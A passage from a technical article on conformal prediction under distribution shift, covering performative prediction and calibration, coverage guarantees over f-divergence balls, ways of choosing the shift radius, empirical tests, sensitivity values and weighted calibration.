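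Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L in pilot deployments, reducing it if it is 1 or more, and otherwise collecting at least 1/(1 − L)² times the usual amount of data. The estimate would have to be very precise, because going from L = 0.90 to 0.95 raises the factor from 100 to 400.

### The equilibrium may never arrive

Mahrous and Di Pietro focus on the equilibrium because, they say, organisations retrain deployed systems until they stabilise. In the impossibility proof, however, stabilising would take a very long time. With u = 1/(8n), retraining from a prediction of 50% needs about 4n rounds to reach either end of the range, which is four times the lender's number of cases.

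The lender also has little reason to start retraining. If it keeps predicting 5%, close to 5% of borrowers default in both environments, and a prediction set containing only "repay" covers about 95% of them, so the lender does not need to know which environment it is in. Retraining would reduce the average squared error by only u², far too small to notice.

### Calibrated probabilities are always attainable

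A forecast is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who receive a forecast of 30% go on to default, and multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many specified groups. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always achieve multicalibration, up to an error of order 1/√n, even if outcomes jump abruptly as the forecast changes. This seems to conflict with the impossibility theorem. The method runs an online calibration algorithm for n rounds and then, for each new person, picks one of the n resulting prediction rules at random. Outcomes may respond to forecasts, but features must stay the same, so the result does not cover people who manipulate their features.

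Mahrous and Di Pietro respond that calibration concerns probabilities, while a useful prediction set must exclude some labels. In an example from Perdomo, the share of positive outcomes is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50% and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is exactly right, but choosing randomly between 50% and a number just above it produces forecasts that are calibrated to any desired precision. These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and a prediction set with only one label would not reach 90% coverage.

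The two results also concern different distributions. Perdomo's forecasts are calibrated on the data they bring about, while the impossibility theorem is about the exact equilibrium. In the pair of environments from the proof, every prediction between u and 1 − u is within u of the resulting share of defaults, so even the lender who stays at 5% is almost perfectly calibrated. Multicalibrated forecasts can be far from the exact equilibrium even though Perdomo proves that they are approximately stable, meaning that no rule in a chosen comparison class would have a much lower squared error on the current data.

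Under the current distribution, calibrated forecasts can produce valid prediction sets. If the lender omits "default" only when the forecast probability of default is 10% or less, at least 90% of the borrowers who get "repay" alone will repay, up to the calibration error. Calibration does not guarantee that many forecasts will be that low, so few borrowers may get such a set.

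## Coverage for every distribution in an f-divergence ball

A clinic that takes its model to a new hospital may not know what will change, has no list of manipulations to guard against, and at first has no outcomes from the new patients. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) require the clinic to specify only how far the new distribution may be from the old one. Their prediction sets then reach the target coverage for every distribution within that distance. The method raises the threshold without changing the model or the score.

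### Measuring the shift

Let P be the distribution of the calibration data and Q the distribution of the new data. For each kind of case, the likelihood ratio r is how many times as common the case is under Q as under P. An f-divergence applies a function f to this ratio and averages the result over the old distribution:

D_f(Q‖P) = average of f(r) under P.

The function f must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0. If the distribution does not change, r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The divergence is never negative, because r averages 1 under P and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

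We can compare the three most common choices of f on the earlier example, where a minority grows from 10% to 50% of patients. Minority patients become five times as common (r = 5), and the others become 0.56 times as common (r = 0.56). The chi-squared divergence of this shift is ½ × (0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.44²) = 0.89.

| Divergence | f(r) | Minority grows from 10% to 50% | Minority shrinks from 50% to 10% |
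|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the distance of r from 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Kullback–Leibler | r log r | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared | ½(r − 1)² | 0.89 | 0.32 |

Except for total variation, the result depends on which distribution comes first. When a rare group becomes common, the ratios are large, and the chi-squared divergence squares them.

The ½ in the last row is a convention, and papers differ on it. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) uses (r − 1)², which doubles every divergence. Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with the ½ but attach their closed formula to (r − 1)², although the formula is only correct with the ½. All figures below use the ½. If a clinic chooses a radius of 0.1 assuming the ½ and its software leaves it out, coverage can be 87% instead of the 90% target.

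### From the data to a coin flip

The f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. The ball is large because features and labels can change together in any way within this bound, but two simplifications make it manageable.

Whether the set contains the true label depends only on that label's score, so the clinic needs to consider only how the distribution of scores can change. The likelihood ratio of a score is the average of the individual ratios of the patients who share it, and f of an average is at most the average of f. Grouping patients by score can therefore lower the divergence but never raise it, which is the data processing inequality. If the data shift by at most ρ, so do the scores. The guarantee also covers larger shifts of the data, as long as the scores shift by no more than ρ.

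The same argument works a second time. Fix a threshold t, and let β be the share of old cases whose true label scores at most t. If we record only whether each case is covered or missed, the old distribution becomes a coin that lands on "covered" with probability β, and the new one a coin with some other probability z. The divergence between the two coins is again at most ρ:

βf(z/β) + (1 − β)f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

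Cauchois and colleagues define g(β) as the smallest z that satisfies this inequality. Coverage at threshold t is then at least g(β) for every distribution in the ball.

For the chi-squared divergence, the left-hand side simplifies to (β − z)²/(2β(1 − β)). Setting this equal to ρ and solving for the smaller z gives

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if the result is negative. With ρ = 0.1, a threshold that covers 90% of the old cases covers at least 0.9 − √(0.2 × 0.09), or 77%, of the new ones.

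To guarantee 1 − α, the clinic needs a threshold for which g(β) is at least 1 − α. Since g never falls as β rises, there is a lowest level β that suffices, written g⁻¹(1 − α). The worst-case quantile, the largest value that the 1 − α quantile of the scores can take over the whole ball, is therefore an ordinary quantile of the old scores at the higher level g⁻¹(1 − α). This level depends on f, ρ and α but not on the distribution of the data. Cauchois and colleagues find it by binary search, which works for any suitable f. For the chi-squared divergence, one can also solve a quadratic equation:

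g⁻¹(1 − α) = [1 − α + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρα(1 − α))] / (1 + 2ρ).

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this is (1 + √0.028)/1.2 = 0.973. The clinic calibrates for 97.3% coverage and gets at least 90% under every distribution in the ball.

### The shift that does the most damage

The bound cannot be improved, because some distribution in the ball attains it. That distribution multiplies the old probability of every case scoring above the threshold by one constant greater than 1, and that of every other case by one constant less than 1, so relative probabilities within each group stay the same. Its divergence from the old distribution equals the divergence between two coins whose probabilities of heads are the new and old coverage, so none of the permitted radius is used on changes that don't affect coverage.

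At ρ = 0.1, 2.7% of the old cases score above the raised threshold. In the worst shift, these cases become 3.7 times as common and make up 10% of the new cases, while all the others become 0.93 times as common. Almost all of the divergence (0.097 out of 0.1) comes from the cases above the threshold.

The table gives the results for a 90% target and the chi-squared divergence. The values in the last column hold when the score is an absolute error and the errors are normally distributed around zero.

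| Radius ρ | Level of the quantile | How many times as common the hardest cases become | Increase in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.935 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 3.7 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.995 | 22 | 72% |

The level is the same for every dataset, but the resulting increase in interval width depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors twice as large are a quarter as common, which is a slower decline than in a normal distribution, the interval at ρ = 1 is 4.7 times as wide as the ordinary one.

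The required level also depends on f, so a radius can be interpreted only when the divergence is specified. At ρ = 0.01, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a level of 0.937, nearly the same as the chi-squared divergence, because the two functions almost agree when r is close to 1. At ρ = 0.1 it gives 0.983, and the hardest cases become six times as common. At ρ = 1 it gives 0.999998, because r log r grows much more slowly than ½(r − 1)², which allows a few very hard cases to become about 57,000 times as common.

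### Total variation

For total variation, the divergence between the two coins is the difference between β and z, so g(β) = β − ρ, or zero if ρ is larger than β. The required level is therefore 1 − α + ρ. With a 90% target and ρ = 0.05, the clinic uses the 95% quantile. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *When Environments Shift*, a study of how vehicles can plan safe routes among others whose behaviour changes.

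The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues doesn't strictly cover total variation, because it requires f(r) to grow faster than r, and the function for total variation grows only in proportion to r. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) cover it in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. They study shifts that move every case slightly and a few cases arbitrarily far, and total variation is the special case without the slight movements. They prove that the worst-case quantile is the ordinary one at the higher level, and that the lowest coverage at a fixed threshold is exactly ρ below the coverage before the shift.

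This matches the inequality in the first section, where ordinary calibration loses at most TV(P, Q). *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same bound for a method that decides when a solver can stop early, and also proves a version for a single calibration set. With 999 cases, a 90% target and a shift of 0.03, coverage is at least 82.7% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

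Once ρ reaches α, the required level is 1 and the sets become vacuous. A shift of that size could give a fraction α of the cases the highest possible score, so no lower threshold would guarantee coverage. Ai and Ren put the limit at 2α, which fits total variation defined without the factor of ½, but their definition includes that factor.

For the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences, the level stays below 1 however large ρ is, because both divergences are large when a very rare kind of case becomes common. For the same reason, both are usually infinite for shifts that bring in cases the old data could never contain, a limitation that matters for feature manipulation.

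The difference can be large even for moderate shifts. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 limits the total variation distance only to √(0.1/2), or about 0.22. A clinic that knew only the total variation bound would have to return every label to guarantee 90% coverage, but with the chi-squared bound it can use the 97.3% quantile.

### With a finite calibration set

In practice, the clinic does not know the distribution of the old scores and has to estimate the quantile from n calibration cases. The simplest way is to take the k-th smallest score with k = ⌈n g⁻¹(1 − α)⌉. Suppose the calibration cases are independent draws from the old distribution, and the new case is an independent draw from a distribution at a true divergence of ρ\* from it. Cauchois and colleagues prove that

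coverage ≥ g\*(k/(n + 1)),

where g\* is the function g computed with ρ\* instead of ρ. (Their abstract asks only for exchangeable data, but the theorem assumes independent draws.)

The proof combines the coin argument with the rank argument from the first section. For any given calibration set, coverage is at least g\* of the share of old cases that score at most t. By the rank argument, this share is at least k/(n + 1) on average. Because g\* is convex, the average of g\* is at least g\* of the average.

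If the true divergence is at most ρ, coverage can fall slightly short of the target because k/(n + 1) can be below g⁻¹(1 − α). The shortfall is at most c/(n + 1), where c is the level g⁻¹(1 − α) times the slope of g at that level. For a 90% target, c is about 1.2 at ρ = 0.01, 2.2 at ρ = 0.1 and 11.3 at ρ = 1. With 999 cases, the shortfall is at most about 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively.

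Cauchois and colleagues also give a correction that removes the shortfall. They replace α with a slightly smaller value,

αₙ = 1 − g((1 + 1/n) g⁻¹(1 − α)),

and compute the worst-case quantile for that. The formula looks complicated, but g and its inverse cancel, and the corrected threshold is just the k-th smallest score with

k = ⌈(n + 1) g⁻¹(1 − α)⌉.

This is ordinary split conformal prediction with a higher target, g⁻¹(1 − α) instead of 1 − α. With 100 cases and ρ = 0.1, the uncorrected version uses the 98th smallest score and guarantees 89.4% coverage, while the corrected version uses the 99th and guarantees the full 90%.

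For total variation, the same rule works with the level 1 − α + ρ. Rahaman and colleagues use a version from Aolaritei and colleagues that takes a score one rank higher, which is safe but unnecessary.

### How many calibration cases it takes

As in ordinary calibration, the threshold is finite only if k is at most n. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, state the condition explicitly. They apply the corrected quantile to optimisation problems in which a constraint has to hold with a chosen probability. The smallest sufficient number of cases is

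n ≥ g⁻¹(1 − α) / (1 − g⁻¹(1 − α)), rounded up.

Ordinary calibration with a 90% target needs at least 9 cases. With the chi-squared divergence, the minimum rises to 15 at ρ = 0.01, 36 at ρ = 0.1 and 218 at ρ = 1. For large radii it is roughly 2ρ/α², so a stricter target needs many more cases. At ρ = 1, a 95% target needs 838. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the minimum grows exponentially with the radius, and at ρ = 1 a 90% target needs about 570,000 cases.

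The clinic in the first section's example had nine patients and a target of 80%. For a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the required level is 0.896, and k = ⌈10 × 0.896⌉ = 9. The threshold rises from 0.62 to the largest of the nine scores, 0.91. The new patient's set still contains influenza and bronchitis but not pneumonia, which scored 0.95, so the extra protection doesn't enlarge this patient's set. With only nine patients, even a modest radius of 0.06 raises the level to 0.903 and k to 10, so the clinic has to return every diagnosis for everyone.

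The minimum number of calibration cases only ensures a finite threshold. At that minimum, k equals n and the threshold is the largest calibration score, which can vary widely between calibration sets. Even with 999 cases, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point without shift. Under the worst shift, it is about 1.2 points at ρ = 0.1 and 2.4 points at ρ = 1, because the threshold then depends on a few extreme scores and the shift multiplies any error in the share of cases above it.

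### When the shift is larger than ρ

The theorem also bounds coverage when the true divergence exceeds the radius. With a large calibration set, coverage is at least g\*(g⁻¹(1 − α)), so it does not collapse as soon as the shift leaves the ball. The table shows this lower bound for a 90% target and the chi-squared divergence.

| Radius used in calibration | True divergence 0.01 | True divergence 0.1 | True divergence 1 |
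|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary calibration) | 86% | 77% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a clinic prepares for a divergence of 0.1 but the true divergence is 1, it can lose up to 16 percentage points of coverage, compared with 42 if it had not prepared. Cauchois and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but the coverage bound for a clinic that prepared for 0.1 still reaches zero at a true divergence of about 18.

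The clinic needs an estimate of the true divergence to know which column of the table applies to it. Choosing ρ is a separate problem that the theorem does not solve.

### Coverage within groups

Coverage remains marginal, so some people in each distribution may have coverage far below 90%. The ball gives groups some protection, however, because a group can be treated as a new population. If the new population consists only of a group that made up a share q of the old one, its members become 1/q times as common, and the chi-squared divergence of this shift is ½(1/q − 1). A ball of radius 1 therefore guarantees 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a third of the old population, even if nobody has identified the group. At ρ = 0.1 the group has to make up at least 83%, so minority groups don't get this guarantee.

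Covering every group of 10% or more in this way would take a radius of 4.5, a level of 0.9989 and at least 918 calibration cases. The 99% quantile and 99 calibration cases would be enough for this purpose, because prediction sets that miss only 1% of all old cases cannot miss more than 10% of any such group. The ball requires more because it also contains shifts that concentrate on much smaller groups. If the clinic knows who belongs to the minority, it can calibrate on that group separately, which takes only nine of the group's own cases.

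### Why the sets usually cover too much

The worst shift must raise the frequency of exactly the cases that score above the clinic's threshold, all by the same factor. A different threshold would have a different worst shift. Changes in a patient population rarely follow the model's errors so closely. Most also alter many things that have no effect on coverage but still count towards the divergence.

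The growing minority illustrates how large the difference can be. With an 80% target, the ordinary threshold covered 80% of the old patients and 60% of the new ones. The chi-squared divergence between the two populations is 0.89, and some shift of that size would have lowered coverage to 27%. But between a coin that lands on "covered" 80% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time, the divergence is only 0.125. The rest of the 0.89 comes from changes in the mix of patients that do not affect how many of them the sets cover. (The bound from total variation, 40%, is closer to the truth here, so the chi-squared divergence is not always the better choice.)

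If the clinic had known the divergence exactly and set ρ to 0.89, it would have used the 98.1% quantile, and its prediction sets would have missed 1.9% of the old patients. No type of patient became more than five times as common, so the sets would have missed at most 9.4% of the new patients. Coverage would have been at least 90.6%, although the clinic asked for only 80%.

A radius of 0.125 would have been enough, with a level of 0.929 instead of 0.981. But to calculate that radius, the clinic would need to know how often the ordinary sets miss the new patients' diagnoses, and it does not have those diagnoses yet. Ai and Ren also argue that protecting against every joint shift of features and labels can be overly conservative in practice. They reduce the excess by estimating the change in the features, which the clinic can observe as soon as new patients arrive.

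## Choosing the radius, and tests on real shifts

The clinic has to choose ρ before it has any diagnoses from the new hospital, and it cannot work out the right value from its calibration data. Suppose two clinics have identical calibration sets, but one opens a branch across the street and the other on another continent. Any formula that uses only the calibration set gives both the same radius, although they need very different ones.

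Some standard formulas derive a radius from the data, but they account only for the chance difference between a sample and its own population. They make the ball around the sample large enough to contain that population, usually with 95% probability. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes a common one, which uses the fact that, for a sample of n cases, 2n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between sample and population approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For data with ten categories, this gives a radius of 0.0085 with 1,000 cases and 0.00085 with 10,000. The radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while the distance to the new hospital stays the same.

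More data from the old population therefore do not help. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) estimated a lower bound on how well the worst-affected quarter of a population fares under a policy, then applied it to a population with a different mix of people. Without a radius, the bound was almost never valid, whether the sample had 40, 150 or 600 cases. Choosing a model because it performs better on the old data is no safer. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), doing so lowered coverage under shift from 1.00 to 0.54 on one dataset and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on another.

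### Searching the old data for weak spots

Cauchois and colleagues suggest checking how coverage varies within the calibration data. The model may do badly on some large group of current patients, and a future population may well contain more people like them.

Their main procedure looks for such groups by cutting the feature space into slices. A direction is a weighted combination of the features, and a slice contains everyone for whom this combination lies between two values. If all the weight is on age, for instance, a slice is an age range. The analyst chooses the smallest slice to consider, as a share δ of the calibration cases, and the share of directions to protect, such as 95%. Then:

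1. Draw a large number of random directions.
2. For a candidate threshold, find the slice with the lowest coverage along each direction.
3. Take the lowest threshold at which this worst slice has at least 1 − α coverage for 95% of the directions.
4. Set ρ to the largest radius whose worst-case quantile does not exceed that threshold.

Suppose the clinic wants 90% coverage and, to keep things simple, considers only age and slices of at least a third of its patients. At the ordinary threshold, coverage is 75% for the oldest third and 97.5% for everyone else. The clinic raises the threshold until coverage for the oldest third reaches 90%. By then it is 99% for the others and 96% overall. With the chi-squared divergence, the radius that corresponds to the 96% quantile is

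ρ = (0.96 − 0.90)² / (2 × 0.96 × 0.04) = 0.047.

The slices need only the 96% quantile because the procedure checks particular groups instead of assuming that the worst possible group exists. A ball that protects every possible third of the patients needs the 99.5% quantile.

The procedure finds the threshold first, and the clinic could use that threshold without computing ρ. Computing ρ shows that the same prediction sets also keep their coverage under other shifts of size up to ρ, including changes in how the diagnosis depends on the features.

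Cauchois and colleagues prove that if the calibration cases are independent draws, then for about 95% of directions, coverage in every large enough slice is at least 1 − α minus an error. They also show that the threshold is not needlessly high when scores vary continuously, because about 5% of directions have a slice whose coverage is at most slightly above 1 − α. The error is proportional to √(V log n / (δn)), where V measures the complexity of the slices and grows with the number of features, but the theorem does not give the constant. With V = 10, δ = 1/3 and 5,000 cases, the square root alone is 0.23, so the result describes what happens with very large samples and gives the clinic no usable number.

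The theorem also concerns only slices of the old population. We can only guess whether the new population will resemble one of them, and Cauchois and colleagues call the methodology "still heuristic".

Random directions can miss a problem that depends on a single feature. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated, standardised features, one of which is age. Then 95% of random directions have a correlation below 0.2 with age. If the model's errors depend only on age, slices along those directions look harmless because their age mix is much the same as the whole population's. The few directions that would reveal the problem are mostly among the 5% that the procedure ignores.

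### Using a regression to find the direction

Cauchois and colleagues' other procedure estimates one bad direction instead of drawing thousands at random. It splits the calibration set in half and fits a linear regression on one half to predict the scores from the features. The fitted weights point towards patients with larger scores. On the other half, the procedure raises the threshold until every large enough slice along that direction has 1 − α coverage, and then computes ρ as before. A variant takes the direction from a linear classifier that separates the higher half of the scores from the lower half.

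Slices along the estimated direction have the same kind of guarantee as the random ones. Extending it to all directions requires much stronger assumptions. Scores must tend to rise steadily along one direction, and the group above any cut-off on that direction must have higher scores than any group at least as large above a cut-off on another direction. If the regression estimate also converges to this direction as the data grow, the worst coverage over all such groups is at least 1 − α in the limit.

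A model of medical costs would satisfy the ordering assumption if the features were normally distributed and costs became steadily less predictable with age. But if the model made its largest errors for the very young and the very old, scores would have no linear trend in age. The regression would give age almost no weight and might return a direction unrelated to the errors.

### Tests on tilted data

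To test the ball with a fixed radius, Cauchois and colleagues used nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They split each dataset into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, trained a random forest and aimed for 95% coverage, repeating this 50 times. They created shifts by giving more weight to test cases at one end of the direction in which the features vary most. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction frequently fell below 95%, sometimes far below, even when the shift was small.

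They set ρ to 0.01, roughly the median chi-squared divergence of the tilts across all nine datasets. A clinic would not know this median, so the experiment does not test how well an analyst can choose ρ. With a 95% target, this radius amounts to ordinary calibration at 97.3%.

The robust method kept average coverage consistently above 95% on five datasets (abalone, delta ailerons, kinematics, puma and airfoil), but ordinary calibration did not. The robust method failed to maintain coverage on the banking, Boston housing and California housing data. Cauchois and colleagues attribute these failures to larger shifts, but they also describe the shift in the ailerons data as larger, and the method maintained coverage there.

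The reported divergences for the five successes are 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65. All exceed the radius, so the theorem did not guarantee 95% coverage for any of them. For airfoil, whose divergence was 3.65, it guaranteed only 53%. Actual coverage was much higher because the tilt did not concentrate on the cases with the highest scores.

A simulation shows the same gap between shifts in the features and shifts in the scores. Cauchois and colleagues generated ten normally distributed features and moved the mean of one by two standard deviations, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 26.8. They chose ρ by sampling 5,000 directions, using slices that each held at least a third of the data. Coverage stayed at the 95% target for a fairly wide range of models, from correct to moderately wrong. When the model is correct, its errors are pure noise, so moving the features does not change the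 scores. The more the model's errors depend on the features, the more the scores shift and the more coverage ordinary calibration loses.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

The most realistic tests used shifts that nobody had designed. Other researchers had built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by carefully repeating the original procedures, and published models were less accurate on them. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on 70% of the original images and calibrated it on the remaining 30%. They then measured coverage on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 new ImageNet images, and 50,000 additional handwritten digits from MNIST.

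With ordinary calibration, prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. Ignoring sampling error, a drop from 95% to 88% requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.052, and a drop from 90% to 80% requires at least 0.056. Even a faithful attempt to recreate a dataset therefore produced a divergence more than five times as large as ρ = 0.01.

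Cauchois and colleagues chose ρ by random directions, by regression and by the classifier variant. All three methods gave consistently higher coverage than ordinary calibration. They describe the resulting prediction sets as "not substantially larger" than the ordinary ones, but plot the sizes without giving the numbers.

All three procedures worked about equally well, which is surprising because the new images are unlikely to resemble a slice of the old ones. The simplest explanation is that each procedure raised the threshold by a reasonable amount, which helps against any shift that makes scores larger. Comparing them with a crude rule, such as always using the 98% quantile, would have shown whether searching for weak slices has any further benefit.

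### Estimating the radius from other shifts

Aolaritei and colleagues used neither procedure, calling both complex and restrictive, and tuned ρ by hand when they compared their own method with the chi-squared ball. They found coverage so sensitive to ρ that it was hard to pick a value without making the prediction sets too large. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise measured coverage on corrupted images for a grid of radii and picked one that gave coverage just above the target.

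Tuning of this kind requires labelled cases from the new distribution, and a clinic that has such cases can calibrate on them directly. Estimating ρ from labelled test data is therefore useful mainly when the estimate also applies to another shift that has no labels yet.

A simulator can supply examples of shifts in advance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts whether drones will fly safely through a field of obstacles. The study simulated 1,000 flights at a reference speed of 6 and 500 at 5.9, estimated a smooth density for the scores at each speed, and computed the total variation distance between the two densities. The resulting radius was 0.172 for a single drone in a swarm of five. When the task involved communication within the swarm, it was 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for swarms of five, seven and ten.

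With these radii, robust calibration reached the 80% target that ordinary calibration missed. But the radius estimates used the same pool of flights as the test, so the experiment does not show how well a radius transfers from a simulator to reality. Total variation also used up the permitted miscoverage quickly. A speed reduction of less than 2% took 0.172 of the 0.2 available, and with a 90% target, which permits only 0.1, the method could not have guaranteed anything for the single drone.

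Rahaman and colleagues reduce the radius by making the calibration data more similar to the new conditions. A self-driving vehicle observes the sideways speed of nearby vehicles. A generative model trained on data from several traffic conditions then produces synthetic prediction errors for that speed, and the vehicle calibrates on these. The radius only has to cover the difference between synthetic and real errors, rather than the whole difference between old and new traffic.

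They say this difference cannot be known without prior knowledge and propose to estimate it from a few real trajectories or to bound it using the generative model's measured error. For conditions with no data, they pool data from the most similar known conditions. The experiments measure the shift by the furthest any score has to move (the ∞-Wasserstein distance) rather than by an f-divergence.

Rahaman and colleagues simulated ten increasingly shifted environments, trained the generative model on every other one, and aimed for 90% coverage. Calibrating on a single old environment led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Calibrating on synthetic data without a radius still led to some violations. With a radius, coverage stayed on target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. However, four of the five unseen environments lay between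 two that the model was trained on, so the experiment mostly tests interpolation. They leave other vehicles' reactions to the self-driving one for future work.

An organisation that has been through many shifts can treat them as a sample. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball so that the ball contains the test-time distribution with a chosen probability. The clinic could set its radius in the same way, by measuring the divergence at 19 earlier branch openings and taking the 18th smallest as ρ. If the next branch is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its divergence is within ρ with at least 90% probability. Coverage of 90% within the ball then guarantees only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% overall, because coverage is not guaranteed for shifts outside the ball.

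This approach moves the exchangeability assumption from patients to hospitals, where it can also fail. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested radii chosen so that the sets would contain the new distribution 95% of the time. When the context changed, sets with a radius calibrated without regard to context contained it 88.8% of the time, and sets with a radius that a model had learned to adapt to the context contained it only 70.3% of the time. The failures were concentrated in contexts outside the range of the training data and in cases where the model was wrong. A smaller learned radius did not indicate greater reliability.

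Unlabelled data from the new hospital show how the features have changed, but not whether diagnoses now depend on them differently. Correia and Louizos use such data to bound the total gap in coverage between calibration and test scores, which avoids choosing a radius. There is also some evidence that shifts in the features can predict shifts in how outcomes depend on them. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites. After putting both kinds of shift on a common scale, they found that the change in outcomes for people with the same features was usually smaller than the change in the features.

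Intervals based on this pattern kept their coverage. Worst-case bounds did too, but they were too wide. Jin and colleagues studied estimates of average effects, not prediction sets. They limit their conclusion to settings where people try to keep conditions the same and the differences come from many small accidents, so a lender whose applicants look for weaknesses in its model cannot rely on it.

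### The radius as a sensitivity value

If nobody knows the true divergence, the clinic can fix a threshold and report the largest shift under which the sets still reach their target, rather than guess ρ and compute a threshold from it. The reported statement is true whatever the new hospital is like. This responds to the objection that coverage "for all shifts up to ρ" is not a guarantee when the true divergence is unknown.

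If a share β of the old cases scores at most the threshold, the largest chi-squared radius is

ρ = (β − (1 − α))² / (2β(1 − β)).

Cauchois and colleagues use this quantity in the last step of their procedures. For a 90% target, it gives:

| Old cases covered | Chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | How many times as common missed cases can become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 2 |
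| 97% | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.090 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 4.9 | 0.37 | 0.099 | 100 |

The last column is the easiest to explain to a doctor. If the sets miss 1% of the old patients, coverage stays at 90% or more unless misses become over ten times as common. The radii express the same fact in other units, which are useful only if the clinic can compare them with shifts it has measured, such as the divergence between two of its branches. *The s-value* (2021), which measures how large a shift would overturn a statistical result, similarly says that the threshold for stability should depend on the shift one expects between settings.

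The Kullback–Leibler column is a special case of an existing measure of stability, the smallest shift that raises a model's average error to a given limit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that engineers can more easily decide how much error they can tolerate than how large an uncertainty set should be. This is a good reason to report the radius as a result rather than require it as an input. The clinic still has to judge whether a shift of that size is likely.

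Comparing the radius with the divergence of a measured shift tends to be cautious. In *Welfare at Risk*, the shift had a chi-squared divergence of 0.080, but the bound was valid with a radius of only 0.028. So prediction sets with a sensitivity value of 0.028 might remain valid under a shift of 0.080, although the theorem could not guarantee it.

The value is also uncertain when it depends on a few extreme scores. With 999 calibration cases and the 990th smallest score as the threshold, the sets cover 99% of old cases on average over calibration sets, which gives a value of 0.41. For a single calibration set, the true share of old cases covered could easily be anywhere from 98.3% to 99.5%, which corresponds to values between about 0.2 and 0.95.

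The clinic can also compute a value for each patient and label. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021), which applies conformal prediction to medical and educational treatments, reports a similar value for each person, namely how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be before the interval for the treatment's effect included zero. Confounding means that something other than the treatment influences both who receives it and how they fare. In the paper's education data, 7.2% of students had a value above 2, and some reached 5.

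In the example with nine calibration patients and an 80% target, pneumonia stays out of the new patient's set for any chi-squared radius up to 0.056. The clinic could tell the doctor that this exclusion allows for shifts up to that size. If the true shift is no larger than a radius ρ chosen in advance, the probability that a patient's true diagnosis stays excluded up to a radius above ρ is at most 20%.

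A single number still does not show which kinds of shift are dangerous. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that any finding breaks under some shift, and measures how far the distribution of one chosen variable can move before the finding breaks, if the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. In the example with age slices, the raised threshold covered 90% of the oldest third and 99% of everyone else. Its overall sensitivity value was only 0.047, but coverage cannot fall below 90% if only the proportions of these two groups change.

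## Narrowing the set of shifts with what is known

A clinic can tell from a new hospital's unlabelled records how the distribution of the features X has changed (covariate shift), but not how the distribution of the label Y given X has changed (outcome shift). Using a single ball around the joint distribution treats both shifts as unknown, and so guards against feature changes that the clinic could have measured.

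The waste is easy to calculate for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the divergence of a joint shift is the divergence of the features plus the average divergence of the outcomes given the features. In the earlier example, a minority grew from 10% to 50% of patients, a divergence of 0.51. If the outcomes given the features also shift by an average divergence of 0.01, the joint ball needs a radius of 0.52. 90% coverage then requires the 99.98% quantile and at least 4,700 calibration cases. If the clinic corrects separately for the new mix of patients, it needs a radius of only 0.01 and the 93.7% quantile.

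### Weighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes this correction. Let w(x) be how many times as common features x are among the new patients as among the old ones. Calibration case i then counts with weight

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x are the new patient's features. The new patient's own share of the weight goes to a score of infinity, which replaces the n + 1 in the ordinary formula. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If only the features have shifted and the weights are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α.

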